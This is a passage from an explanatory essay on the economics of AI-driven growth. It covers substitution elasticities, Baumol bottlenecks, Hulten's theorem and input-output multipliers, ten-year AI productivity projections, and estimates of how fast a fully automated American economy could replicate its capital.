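| σ | 10 percent more of one input | Twice as much | A thousand times as much |
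|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.47 | 359 |

A 10 percent increase in an input raises output by 4 or 5 percent whatever σ is, because the gain from a small change depends almost entirely on the input's cost share. The gain from a thousandfold increase ranges from 8 percent to several hundredfold, depending on σ.

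Economists estimate σ from how spending responds to prices. When an input becomes more expensive, its share of spending rises if σ is below 1 and falls if σ is above 1. The main difficulty is that prices and technology move together. If furniture makers switch to designs that need more wood, they push up both the price of wood and their spending on it, which makes wood look harder to replace than it is. The more careful studies use price changes with an outside cause, such as a tariff cut.

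### Consumer goods and sectors

Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, divided American consumption from 1947 to 2010 into agriculture, manufacturing and services in two ways. The first method classified each purchase by the final product, so a cotton shirt counted entirely as manufacturing. This gave a σ of 0.85. The second divided each purchase among the industries that contributed to it, so the shirt's price was split between the farm that grew the cotton, the factory and the shop. This gave a σ of 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

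Both numbers can be right because most products contain several kinds of work. Suppose service work makes up 90 percent of the cost of a haircut and half the cost of a shirt, factory work makes up the rest, and people spend equally on both products. If service work becomes 10 percent more expensive, the price of a haircut rises by 9 percent and the price of a shirt by 5 percent. With σ at 0.85 between the two products, people buy about 3.4 percent fewer haircuts relative to shirts. Because shirts also need service work, the economy's use of service work relative to factory work falls by only 1.6 percent, which means the elasticity between the two kinds of work is about 0.16.

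The sectors in Baumol's model use only their own labour, so the elasticity near zero fits them better. Herrendorf and colleagues warn against combining an elasticity for final products with productivity figures for industries, which would make bottlenecks look less severe than they are.

They also find that rising incomes would have produced most of the shift in final purchases toward services even if prices hadn't changed. Baumol suspected this income effect, which σ doesn't capture.

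Estimates also depend on how finely a study divides the economy. Buyers substitute one red wine for another far more easily than they substitute cars for furniture. Low values of σ therefore apply to broad categories, and a narrow product that is hard to automate is less likely to hold back the whole economy.

### Inputs that firms buy from one another

*How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* (Atalay, 2017) compared yearly changes in input prices and spending across 30 American industries from 1997 to 2013. Furniture makers, for example, tended to spend a larger share of their input budget on lumber when lumber became more expensive. Atalay used swings in military spending to find price changes with an outside cause, because these swings affect demand for ships, aircraft and tanks, and for the inputs used to make them.

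The estimated elasticity between inputs from different industries was about −0.1, with a 90 percent confidence interval extending to about 0.2. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, so Atalay used 0.1. The elasticity between purchased inputs as a group and the firm's own capital and labour was estimated at 0.8 to 0.9, but too imprecisely to rule out 1.

Peter and Ruane (2022), in *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, found nearly the opposite for materials. India began cutting import tariffs permanently in 1991, and the cuts varied widely across goods. Peter and Ruane compared what Indian factories bought in 1989 and in 1996, which gave the factories up to seven years to adjust. The elasticity between eight broad categories of materials, such as metals, or rubber and plastics, was 3.1, with a 95 percent interval of 1.8 to 4.4.

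Some inputs remained hard to replace even over several years. The elasticity was 0.4 between energy, materials and services, and 0.6 between purchased inputs and the factory's own capital and labour. A factory can replace some metal with plastic in that time, but it still needs electricity. The 0.4 is uncertain, since Peter and Ruane (2018) estimated it at 0.9 in an earlier draft of the same paper.

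### Why short-run estimates are lower

In the first year after a price change, a factory has the same machines, product designs and suppliers. Peter and Ruane point out that over several years it can buy new equipment, reduce waste and reorganize production. These changes cost money, so the factory has little reason to make them if the price rise may soon reverse. The elasticity can therefore be near zero after one year and 3 after seven.

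India and America differ in many ways besides the time that firms had to adjust. But the latest version of the Indian study, *Intermediate Input Substitutability* (Peter and Ruane, 2026), also finds much lower elasticities over shorter periods and after more temporary price changes. When Atalay measures changes over two years instead of one, the elasticity between inputs from different industries rises somewhat, but the elasticity between purchased inputs and the firm's own capital and labour falls somewhat.

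A forecast for several decades should therefore use long-run values, which imply looser bottlenecks, at least between materials. If AI transformed some sectors within two or three years, though, short-run values would be more relevant because the rest of the economy would have little time to adjust. Faster change would make the slow sectors hold back output more at first.

### Capital and labour

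Economists have published thousands of estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily machines replace workers. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues) collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. These average 0.9, but the average falls to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias, reliance on comparisons between countries, and equations that ignore how firms choose their capital.

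Oberfield and Raval, in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used data on individual plants to estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing. They counted both substitution within plants and the movement of production between plants that use more or less machinery. Jones and Tonetti report their result as 0.5 to 0.7. They also cite Young (2025), who included purchased inputs as well and found an elasticity between capital and labour of around 0.4 to 0.5.

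Knoblach and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to what each study assumes about technology. If machines per worker double while labour's share of income stays the same, σ could be 1. It could also be 0.5 if technology has made each worker twice as effective, because the ratio of machines to effective labour would then be unchanged. Quantities and income shares alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Even so, Knoblach and colleagues reject a value of 1 throughout their analysis.

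### Tasks

Models of automation depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is a separate quantity. Jones and Tonetti assume it is 0.3 and support this choice with two kinds of evidence.

The first is the capital–labour estimates, which they treat as an upper bound. Suppose firms spend equal amounts on machines and wages, and wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If σ between tasks is 0.3 and no task moves from workers to machines, firms end up using 3 percent more machinery per worker. But higher wages also lead firms to automate some tasks. If those tasks employ 1 percent of the workers, labour falls by 1 percent and machinery rises by about 1 percent, so machinery per worker rises by about another 2 percentage points. An economist who observes the total increase of 5 percent will report an elasticity of 0.5, although σ between tasks is still 0.3.

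σ could lie anywhere below the bound, and the bound itself is uncertain. Young's estimates put the bound at 0.4 to 0.5, while the top of Knoblach and colleagues' range would allow σ to be as high as 0.8. If the corrected average from Gechert and colleagues is right, σ should be below 0.3.

Other modellers use higher values. Tadepalli reports that calibrated models of AI-driven growth set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on aggregate capital–labour estimates. If Jones and Tonetti's argument is correct, these models treat an upper bound as an estimate and so understate the bottlenecks.

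Their second piece of evidence is the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. When an input becomes much cheaper and its share of income falls, σ is below 1.

The fall is too small to establish a value of 0.3 by itself. Suppose the cost of computing fell by 10 percent a year relative to everything else for 25 years, and the set of tasks stayed fixed. With σ at 0.3, the share would have dropped from 4.3 percent to about 0.7 percent. The actual fall to 3.0 percent implies a σ of about 0.86. But σ could still be 0.3 if computers kept taking over new tasks, which would have raised their share. One cannot estimate σ from the share without knowing how much new work they took over.

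The capital–labour elasticities and the computer share are measurements, and the model implies that σ is lower than the capital–labour elasticity. The value of 0.3 is a reasonable assumption, but the same evidence would also allow 0.2 or 0.5.

### Computing power and research labour

AI's ability to speed up its own development depends partly on whether computing power can replace researchers. AI laboratories use computing power to run both experiments and AI systems that do researchers' work. A laboratory could automate every researcher and still have to wait for experiments to finish.

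The evidence on how easily computing power and research labour replace one another is very imprecise. According to Tadepalli, the estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) in Whitfill and Wu (2025) range from zero, where the two are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, to values at which they are substitutes. At zero, automated researchers would add nothing unless laboratories also got more computing power. Tadepalli's own model leaves out experiments and covers only AI systems that do researchers' work. For σ between research tasks, Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

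Even with a range that wide, learning σ exactly would remove only about 2 percent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result about whether an intelligence explosion occurs. The tighter constraint is usually how quickly AI systems get more research done with the same computing power, which doesn't depend on σ.

### From small changes to a thousandfold increase

Many of these estimates come from small price changes. In three of the four industries that Atalay plots, the relative price of the main input moved by no more than about 6 percent a year. The CES formula extends such estimates to changes of any size by assuming that σ stays the same however abundant one input becomes. Economists assume this because it keeps the mathematics simple. Data on small changes cannot test whether it holds for large ones.

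If the assumption fails, forecasts can be far off. In the two-input economy, for example, σ might be 0.9 for the first tenfold increase in one input but 0.3 after that, because firms make the easy replacements first. A thousandfold increase would then raise output 3.8-fold, but an economist who had measured σ during the first stage would have predicted 16.6-fold. If σ is instead 0.3 at first and 0.9 later, output rises only 1.4-fold. By the time substitution gets easier, the abundant input has lost almost all of its cost share, so adding more of it barely raises output.

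Large changes can also create substitutes that small ones would not. Broadcasting, for example, provided a substitute for live music that earlier estimates of how easily live music could be replaced would have missed.

Erdil and Besiroglu caution that forecasts of explosive growth extrapolate economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Forecasts that bottlenecks will prevent such growth also extrapolate, because they apply a σ estimated from modest price changes to nearly unlimited machine labour.

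Computing is the main exception, because it is an input that has grown more than a thousandfold. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, according to Jones and Tonetti. Computers' modest share of income after that growth is better evidence about very large changes than a regression on yearly price movements. But it comes from decades when people still did most of the work that computers could not.

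## How gains pass between sectors that buy from each other

Baumol's two sectors sell only to consumers, but real firms also sell to one another. A car maker buys steel, electricity, software and legal advice, which economists call intermediate inputs. These purchases affect how much total output rises when one sector improves, and they can change which sector is the bottleneck.

### Hulten's theorem

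Suppose an economy consists of a mill and a bakery. The mill sells $50 of flour to the bakery, which sells $100 of bread to consumers. GDP is $100, because it counts only final sales. If the bakery learns to make 1 percent more bread from the same flour and labour, GDP rises by 1 percent. If the mill learns to make 1 percent more flour, GDP rises by about 0.5 percent, because flour is half of the bakery's costs. If both improve, GDP rises by about 1.5 percent.

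Charles Hulten proved the general rule in 1978. For small changes,

growth of total productivity = λ₁·g₁ + λ₂·g₂ + …

where g₁ is the first sector's total factor productivity (TFP) growth and λ₁ is its sales divided by GDP. The weights add up to more than 1 because the flour counts once in the mill's sales and again in the price of the bread.

The rule applies to an efficient economy. As Baqaee and Farhi (2019) explain in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, such an economy already has its resources where they add most, so moving a few of them after a small improvement brings no further gain. Sales figures are therefore enough to predict the effect of a small change, regardless of who buys from whom or how easily one input replaces another.

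### A multiplier of 2

Suppose every sector spends half of its revenue on intermediate inputs and half on wages, and all sectors become 1 percent more productive. Prices first fall by 1 percent relative to wages. That makes intermediate inputs cheaper, which lowers costs by another 0.5 percent, and the next round lowers them by 0.25 percent. In total, prices fall by 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 percent relative to wages, so output rises by 2 percent. In general, the multiplier on the productivity gain is 1 divided by the share of revenue that goes to wages.

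With several sectors, economists trace the rounds with a matrix Ω, whose entries give the fraction of each sector's revenue that it spends on each supplier. Adding up all the rounds gives the Leontief inverse:

Ψ = I + Ω + Ω² + … = (I − Ω)^(−1)

where I is the identity matrix. For example, let manufacturing spend 10 percent of its revenue on manufactures and 40 percent on services, and let services spend 30 percent on manufactures and 20 percent on services. The Leontief inverse is then:

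| Buyer | Total reliance on manufacturing | Total reliance on services |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Services | 0.50 | 1.50 |

If services become 1 percent more productive, the price of manufactures falls by 0.67 percent relative to wages. This is more than the 0.40 percent implied by manufacturing's direct purchases of services, because its suppliers also use services. Each row adds up to the multiplier of 2. If consumers spend 80 percent of their money on manufactures and 20 percent on services, the weight of services in Hulten's formula is 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 1.50 = 0.83, about four times their share of consumer spending.

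The multiplier is easy to count twice, because productivity figures based on value added already include it. Value added is a sector's gross output minus its purchased inputs. If those inputs are half of revenue, a 1 percent productivity gain measured from gross output is a 2 percent gain measured from value added. In Britain from 1973 to 1995, manufacturing's TFP grew by 0.90 percent a year measured from gross output and 1.85 percent measured from value added.

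These British figures come from Nicholas Oulton, who also calculated that the sales weights of ten broad British sectors added up to 1.29 in 1979 and 1.35 in 1995. The sums are well below 2 partly because they leave out sales within each sector.

A multiplier of 2 doubles the growth rate that a given rate of technical progress produces. But if the multiplier and the rate of progress stay constant, the growth rate stays constant too.

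### When the slow sector sells to other firms

Oulton (2001), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, used intermediate inputs to challenge Baumol's prediction of stagnation. The argument first appeared in a 1999 working paper. Baumol's slow sector makes a final product, such as haircuts. Oulton replaces it with business services that only car makers buy. Consumers buy only cars, and the number of workers is fixed. Car output then grows at

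g = q_C + s·q_B

where q_C and q_B are TFP growth in car-making and in business services, and s is the share of all workers who are in business services.

Suppose q_C is 2 percent, q_B is 0.5 percent, and the slow sector's share of workers rises from 20 to 60 percent. In an economy of cars and haircuts, growth would fall from 1.7 to 1.1 percent. In Oulton's economy, it would rise from 2.1 to 2.3 percent. Progress in car-making applies to everything that goes into a car, including the purchased services, so moving workers out of car factories doesn't reduce its contribution. Growth rises because progress in business services now applies to more workers.

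In Britain, the sales of finance and business services rose from 8 to 20 percent of final output between 1979 and 1995. The sector's TFP grew by only 0.68 percent a year, less than manufacturing's, but Oulton calculates that the shift accounted for 0.08 percentage points of the economy's 0.94 percent annual TFP growth. The effect is small, but by Baumol's argument the shift should have reduced growth.

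The argument fails if the supplier's productivity is falling. According to one American dataset that Oulton cites, TFP in finance, insurance and real estate fell between 1977 and 1991, perhaps because statisticians underestimated the sector's output. The argument also requires that the shift come from firms seeking profit in competitive markets. A government that pushed extra workers into business services would lower output.

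Oulton also has to explain why workers would move into business services. As these services become cheaper relative to labour, car makers buy more of them, but each unit of service also takes fewer workers to produce. The ratio of service workers to car workers rises only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between services and car makers' own labour, is above 1. It then rises at (σ − 1)·q_B a year.

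This condition looks doubtful. Peter and Ruane estimated σ between purchased inputs and a factory's own capital and labour at 0.6, and Baqaee and Farhi use 0.5 in their main model of American industries. Finance and business services grew from 3 or 4 percent of British working hours in 1950 to about 13 percent in 1996, and σ would have to be between 4 and 6 for Oulton's mechanism alone to explain that increase. Other causes must account for most of it. One possible cause is outsourcing, in which firms hire contractors for jobs such as cleaning that their own staff used to do. Oulton suggests that outsourcing may itself bring efficiency gains, because contractors organize the work differently.

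For automation, the most important assumption is that progress in car-making saves purchased services and car workers' labour in equal proportion. But assembly-line robots save only the labour, and each car may need as much outside legal and design work as before. The table compares the two kinds of progress. In every row, services start at 20 percent of costs and improve by 0.5 percent a year, and total growth starts at 2.1 percent.

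| Progress in car-making | σ | Growth after 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves both inputs equally | 2 | 2.12% | 2.15% | 2.5% |
| Saves both inputs equally | 0.3 | 2.09% | 2.07% | 2.0% |
| Saves only car workers' labour | 0.3 | 1.83% | 1.49% | 0.5% |

In the first two rows, growth never falls below car-making's own 2 percent, however slowly business services improve. The third row is Baumol's model with the bottleneck in the production of cars instead of in the shops. A slow sector that sells to other firms can therefore still become a bottleneck if automation only replaces the customers' own workers.

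### Large gains and large losses

Hulten's theorem covers small changes because a sector's share of sales shifts as its productivity changes. Baqaee and Farhi derive the next term. Without intermediate inputs, and with workers free to move between sectors,

change in log output ≈ λ·a + ½·λ(1 − λ)(σ − 1)·a²

where a is the change in the logarithm of the sector's productivity. When σ is below 1, the second term is negative for gains and losses alike, so it shrinks gains and deepens losses. If workers cannot move, (1 − 1/σ) replaces (σ − 1). With σ at 0.3, this makes the term more than three times as large.

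The next table uses the exact CES formula instead of the approximation. The sector's sales are 4 percent of GDP and σ is 0.3.

| The sector's productivity | Hulten's formula | Workers can move | Workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | +9.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| Doubles | +2.8% | +2.2% | +1.4% |
| Halves | −2.7% | −3.5% | −6.2% |
| Falls to a tenth | −8.8% | −19% | −62% |

Walmart and electricity generation each have sales of about 4 percent of American GDP, so they are equally important under Hulten's theorem. Baqaee and Farhi show why losing electricity would be far worse. Almost every producer uses it, so consumers can't avoid a shortage by switching to products that need less. Firms would have to replace electricity with something else, which is harder.

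During the oil crises, between 1973 and 1980, world oil production fell 13 percent below its trend. Oil was 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's formula implies a loss of 0.23 percent of output. But oil's share had risen to 7.6 percent by 1979. Using the average of the two shares, Baqaee and Farhi estimate the loss at 0.61 percent, nearly three times as much.

The same correction applies to long-run growth. If American industries had kept their 1948 sales shares, total TFP would have risen by about 87 percent by 2014. It rose by 68 percent because spending shifted toward industries whose productivity grew slowly. This difference reflects rising incomes as well as changes in prices.

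Baqaee and Farhi also provide evidence on how quickly workers move. With their preferred elasticities, a model of 88 American industries reproduces the four-year swings in sales shares almost exactly if no worker can change industry, but makes them about a third too small if workers move freely. This supports using the last column of the table for sudden changes.

In 2011, Charles Jones combined intermediate inputs with weak links in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* to help explain why some countries are much poorer than others. Unreliable electricity hurts a factory directly and also raises the cost of everything factories buy from one another. With a multiplier of 2, a country whose firms are all 10 percent less productive produces 19 percent less. If inputs are complements, a severe problem with one of them can do similar damage.

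Automation elsewhere can put a sector in a similar position even if the sector's own productivity doesn't fall. If every other sector becomes ten times as productive and electricity generation doesn't improve, electricity becomes as scarce relative to everything else as if its productivity had fallen to a tenth. Total output would still rise, but by much less than tenfold.

### When goods can replace labour

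Purchases between firms can drive output to infinity even without research, but only under a demanding condition. The table illustrates this for an economy with one kind of good, which firms make from labour and the good itself. Each input initially accounts for half of costs. The table shows output, starting from 1, for different elasticities of substitution between labour and purchased goods.

| Productivity | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
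|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Rises by 50 percent | 2 | 2.1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Rises by 90 percent | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 19 |
| Doubles | 3 | 3.3 | 4 | Unlimited |

When σ is 2, firms can make goods from goods alone. Once productivity has doubled, each unit of goods used this way yields another unit without any labour, so the number of workers no longer limits output. If productivity grew at a steady 2 percent a year, output would grow at 4 percent at first, then accelerate and become infinite after 35 years.

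In *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, Nakano and Nishimura (2025) prove a general version for any number of sectors with the same σ. If σ is above 1, a finite rise in productivity can drive prices to zero relative to wages. In one of their examples, where σ is 1.5 and two sectors buy heavily from each other, a 67 percent productivity gain in both is enough. If σ is below 1, no productivity gain can do this, but a large enough fall in productivity can make production impossible, as in the table's top left cell.

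Nakano and Nishimura acknowledge that prices can reach zero only if a finite amount of goods can replace labour completely. The measured elasticities of substitution between purchased inputs and a firm's own capital and labour are mostly below 1. Materials can be much better substitutes for one another, as in Peter and Ruane's estimate of 3.1, but prices still can't reach zero if every product needs people. Ordinary trade between firms therefore gives no reason to expect zero prices. That would change if machines could do all of the work, because goods could then replace labour completely.

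Nakano and Nishimura also find that when σ is below 1, improving two sectors together raises log output by less than the sum of the separate gains. The opposite happens in an economy of ten complementary sectors that sell only to consumers, where removing each bottleneck makes removing the next more valuable. Their result differs because every sector still needs its own labour, which neither improvement replaces. As purchased inputs become cheaper, labour takes a growing share of costs, so further improvements in those inputs raise output less.

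### What the AI projections find

Economists have used these methods to project what AI will add to growth over about ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of Hulten's theorem to tasks. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on each. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI could meaningfully affect 4.6 percent of tasks within a decade and raise productivity in them by about 14 percent. This implies a TFP gain of only 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.06 percentage points a year.

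Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD reached higher figures in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), using a model of many sectors that buy from one another. They combined the direct gain in each sector, the multiplier from cheaper inputs, and the loss from the Baumol effect. In their main scenarios, AI added 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. Faster adoption and more capable AI raised the figure. It fell when gains stayed concentrated in fields such as finance and software, demand responded little to prices, and workers and capital could not move between sectors. Adding robots raised it again by spreading the gains to manual work.

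Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) give a still higher estimate in their later paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*. They project gains for 65 American industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year.

| Projection | Economy | Extra growth a year, in percentage points | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.06 | TFP |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | United States | 0.25 to 0.6 | TFP |
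| *Aggregate Productivity Gains* | United States | Up to 0.9 | TFP |

Estimates for other economies cover a similar range. *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* (Kuusi, 2025) finds 0.14 to 0.44 percentage points of GDP growth for Finland. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) projects 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points of growth in real income per person across OECD and G20 countries.

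Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made two estimates in 2024, one with Acemoglu's formula and one by analogy with earlier technologies. *AI Meets Trade* cites their work as projecting about 0.6 points a year, while Kuusi lists it among estimates well above 1 point.

Most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the OECD economists' comes from how much work they expect AI to affect and how much they expect it to improve that work. The OECD economists assume a 30 percent gain in tasks AI can help with. Without any multiplier, reaching 0.9 points a year would require that gain in nearly a third of the economy's work, about seven times Acemoglu's share of tasks.

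The 30 percent is itself a conservative estimate. In the *Supplemental Appendix* to the 2026 paper, the OECD economists average seven studies of AI at work and get 37 percent, or 31 percent without the studies of programmers. They note that some studies report time saved, which understates the gain in output. A writer who needs 40 percent less time can produce 67 percent more in an hour. With that correction, the average is 57 percent. All seven studies date from 2020 to 2023, so they measure gains from AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

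The 2026 paper finds that the Baumol effect remains small if consumers substitute easily enough between sectors, or if workers and capital can move. This is partly because the assumed gains are small. Suppose half of the economy becomes 30 percent more productive and the other half does not improve. With sales shares fixed, output would rise by 14 percent. With σ at 0.3, it would rise by 13 percent if workers can move and 12 percent if they can't. If the first half became a hundred times as productive instead, output would rise tenfold with fixed shares, but at the same σ it would rise only 2.5-fold if workers can move and 1.35-fold if they can't. A small Baumol effect in a ten-year projection is therefore weak evidence of how bottlenecks would affect output after much larger gains.

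### Why these projections cannot show acceleration

In all of these projections, economists choose the size of the gain before they run the model. They take the improvement in each task from experiments, the range of tasks from job descriptions, and the speed of adoption from assumptions or from earlier technologies such as computers and the internet. The model then calculates how the gains spread through prices and purchases. In these models, higher output doesn't fund more AI research, so it doesn't improve AI or extend it to new tasks.

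An extra 0.9 percentage points of growth a year for a decade leaves productivity 9.4 percent above its old path. If nothing further improves, growth then returns to its previous rate, so the whole gain is a level effect. Kuusi explicitly assumes that productivity in each sector resumes its normal growth from a higher level after the ten-year transition. A larger multiplier would raise that level further, but growth would still slow when the transition ended. Growth might rise for several years while firms adopt AI at an increasing pace, but it would fall again as adoption neared completion.

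Kuusi's results are much more sensitive to further automation than to the productivity gains. In a scenario where one percentage point of income also shifts from labour to computing equipment, GDP grows by 3.1 percent a year instead of the benchmark 1.8 percent. Kuusi cautions that there is little evidence so far of such permanent shifts.

Estimates below 1 point a year are therefore forecasts of what a fixed set of improvements would add, and are not evidence that growth cannot accelerate. Kuusi deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI with general human abilities would drive growth from within the economy. *AI Meets Trade* mentions accelerating growth only for AI that matches or surpasses people in all cognitive tasks, and refers to Trammell and Korinek for that case.

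## When machines produce the machines

The ten-year AI projections treat automation as a fixed set of improvements. If machines could do all the work, people could invest the extra output in machines that build more machines, and the number of workers would no longer limit growth.

The simplest model has one good, which people can either consume or use as a machine. Output is

Y = A·K

where K is the stock of machines and A is how much each machine produces in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output and machines wear out at rate δ, the stock grows at

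g = s·A − δ

Suppose 100 machines produce 50 new ones a year. People consume 22 and invest 28, and 10 old machines wear out, so the stock grows by 18 percent. With 1,000 machines, these quantities are all ten times as large, and growth is still 18 percent. In the equation dy/dt = k·y^(1+e), this is the case e = 0. Growth settles at a constant rate, which depends on how productive the machines are and how much people invest.

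In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate an economy in which machines take over every task within 20 years. Growth settles at 18 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in their business-as-usual scenario. This rate depends heavily on A, which they set at 0.5. With A at 0.25, their formula gives 5.5 percent.

In their model, an economy can start to behave this way before machines can do every task. The simulation starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, and on an automated task one unit does the same work as one person. If machines become able to do more than 82 percent of tasks, there is too little capital to cover them all, so some people keep doing work that machines could do. An extra unit of capital then adds as much output as an extra worker, but only while capital remains scarce. In a scenario where a burst of automation leaves some tasks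 to people, capital catches up after about nine years and labour becomes the bottleneck again.

### A loop of machines

With only one good, there is no supply chain. Suppose instead that an economy has lathes, which it uses only to make presses, and presses, which it uses only to make lathes. Each lathe makes a presses a year, each press makes b lathes a year, and nothing wears out. Then

growth of presses = a · (lathes/presses)

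growth of lathes = b · (presses/lathes)

When both stocks grow at the same rate g, multiplying the two equations gives g² = ab, so

g = √(ab)

With a and b both at 0.1, growth is 10 percent a year. If lathes become four times as good at making presses, growth only doubles, to 20 percent. If there are equal numbers of each machine at the start, the number of presses at first grows at 40 percent a year and the number of lathes at 10 percent. As presses become more plentiful relative to lathes, the two rates converge. They are 22 and 18 percent after five years and both about 20 percent after ten, and they stay there.

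Improving one step raises growth less when the loop is longer. In a loop of ten kinds of machine, each used only to make the next, making one step ten times as fast raises growth by only 26 percent.

Most real machines have several uses, which tightens the limit further. Suppose that making one lathe or one press a year requires five lathes and five presses. Growth is again 10 percent. The table compares the two economies when press-making becomes more productive.

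| Making presses becomes | Growth if each machine only makes the other | Growth if making either requires both |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as productive | 20% | 16% |
| 100 times as productive | 100% | 19.8% |
| Infinitely productive | Unlimited | 20% |

In the last column, lathe-making is the binding sector. The economy still needs five lathes to make one lathe a year, so the number of lathes cannot grow faster than 20 percent a year, however easy presses become to make.

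John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945; first published in German in 1937) works out the general case for any number of goods and production methods. It describes an economy in which the output of every good grows at the same rate, so proportions and prices stay constant. The highest such rate depends on the whole network of sectors that supply one another. Von Neumann assumed that the economy could expand labour and natural resources without limit. Full automation would make that assumption much more realistic for labour.

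### How fast American industry could copy itself

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of forum posts by djbinder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates von Neumann's maximum rate for the United States. It uses government data on 398 sectors and assumes that machines replace every worker but that production methods otherwise stay the same. The growth rate g comes from the equation

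x = Ωx + Dx + g·Cx

where x lists the output of every sector. Per dollar of a sector's output, Ω gives its purchased inputs, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and C the equipment and buildings it needs. Only one value of g allows every sector to have positive output and grow at the same rate.

An example with one sector shows why this rate can be high. Suppose a sector spends 50 cents of each dollar of output on purchased inputs and 5 cents on replacing equipment. It can put the remaining 45 cents into expansion. If a dollar of annual output requires 75 cents' worth of equipment and buildings, the sector can grow by 0.45/0.75, or 60 percent a year.

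The table shows the study's results as more costs are included, first with plants running their current hours and then with plants running around the clock except for necessary downtime. Rates are continuously compounded, so 61 percent means that output rises by 84 percent over a year.

| What the calculation includes | Growth at current hours | Growth around the clock | Doubling time around the clock |
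|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 61% | 85% | 0.8 years |
| + cost of robots and computing | 56% | 79% | 0.9 years |
| + costlier mining and energy | 51% | 70% | 1.0 years |
| + delays in construction and delivery | 45% | 59% | 1.2 years |
| + consumption | 23% | 32% | 2.2 years |

The study finds similar maximum rates for other rich countries. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses different methods and tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology.

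Growth would remain fast even if robots were much more expensive than the study assumes. It assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing people took ten times as much computing power, growth at current hours would fall from 56 to 33 percent a year, still enough to double output in about two years. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent. Construction makes up 20 percent, up from 5 percent today, and machinery 17 percent, up from 1 percent.

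Energy constrains growth more than metals do. If oil and gas extraction required ten times as much capital, growth with round-the-clock production would fall from 79 to 41 percent. The same increase in copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining would reduce it only to 77 percent. The study estimates that there is enough oil to build roughly one more capital stock the size of today's, but not four more. Growth would be 50 percent if nuclear power replaced fossil fuels entirely, and 45 percent with solar power and four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that four hours is far too little, and djbinder agreed. The table's 70 percent figure, meant to cover the switch away from fossil fuels, therefore looks too high.

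Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows this with a one-sector economy that reinvests everything, in which new machines take T years to come into use. Growth then satisfies

g = A·e^(−gT)

If A is 0.8, a one-year delay cuts growth from 80 to 49 percent. Making the machines ten times as productive would then raise growth to only about 160 percent. This is a milder version of Ord's point about the time each round of feedback takes.

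The same part of the series finds that the maximum rate for the United States has more than halved since 1947. Manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital needed per unit of output. If labour became almost free, some of the older methods would be cheaper again. djbinder combines old methods with other changes, such as doing without offices, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. This estimate is much less reliable than the original because several of the adjustments are guesses about how far engineers could simplify equipment.

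The main weakness of the original estimate is that it assumes each sector's average mix of inputs would still apply at a scale nobody has tried. Machinery's share of the economy would have to grow sixteenfold, and the model assumes that every specialized component within a sector can expand along with the rest. When a reader suggested that advanced chip factories might be the bottleneck, djbinder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but accepted that the model could miss a bottleneck inside one of its larger sectors.

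### From today's economy to the fastest path

The American economy could not start growing at these rates as soon as machines took over all the work, because it produces too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. The turnpike theorem, which economists developed in the 1950s, describes the best way to get from one mix of goods to another. Drivers on a long journey often do best to take the motorway, even if it is out of their way. An economy with a distant goal should similarly move quickly to the mix of sectors that grows fastest, stay close to it for most of the period, and switch to the goods it finally wants near the end. This path is much the same whether those goods are electricity or shoes.

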